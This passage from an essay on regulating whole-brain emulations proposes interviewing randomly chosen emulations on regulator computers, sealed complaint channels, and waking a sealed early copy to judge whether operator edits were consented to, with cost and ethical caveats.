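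The regulator should therefore hold interviews on its own computers, with copies it picks at random from those running. The operator could not listen in, edit the answers or restart the conversation until he liked the result. He might still punish every emulation at the site if the regulator took action against him, so the regulator should routinely interview several at each site and never reveal which ones complained.

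Emulations also need a way to reach the regulator between interviews, such as an encrypted message that the operator must pass on but cannot read. The regulator could plant test messages and see whether they arrive. It should give almost no weight to a lack of complaints, and it should treat a complaint as a reason to check the records rather than as proof, since a faulty scan or a hostile editor could produce a false one.

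Bostrom and Shulman propose one defence against an operator who edits his emulations to be content, which is to let earlier saved states of a mind review later changes and approve or veto them after seeing the effects. A regulator could hold a sealed copy from the day of the scan, before the operator could change anything. If the running emulation seemed suspiciously happy with her treatment, officials could wake the sealed copy, show her how her later self was living, and ask whether she would have agreed to it.

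At $4 an hour per processor, this interview would cost between $18,000 and $36,000 an hour, so officials would have to reserve it for cases of serious doubt. The woman they woke would also start forming memories of her own. They could keep the original file sealed and run a duplicate, but on Bradley and Saad's view, deleting the duplicate afterwards would destroy a person. The regulator should at least store her final state, and should tell her before the interview what will happen to her afterwards.
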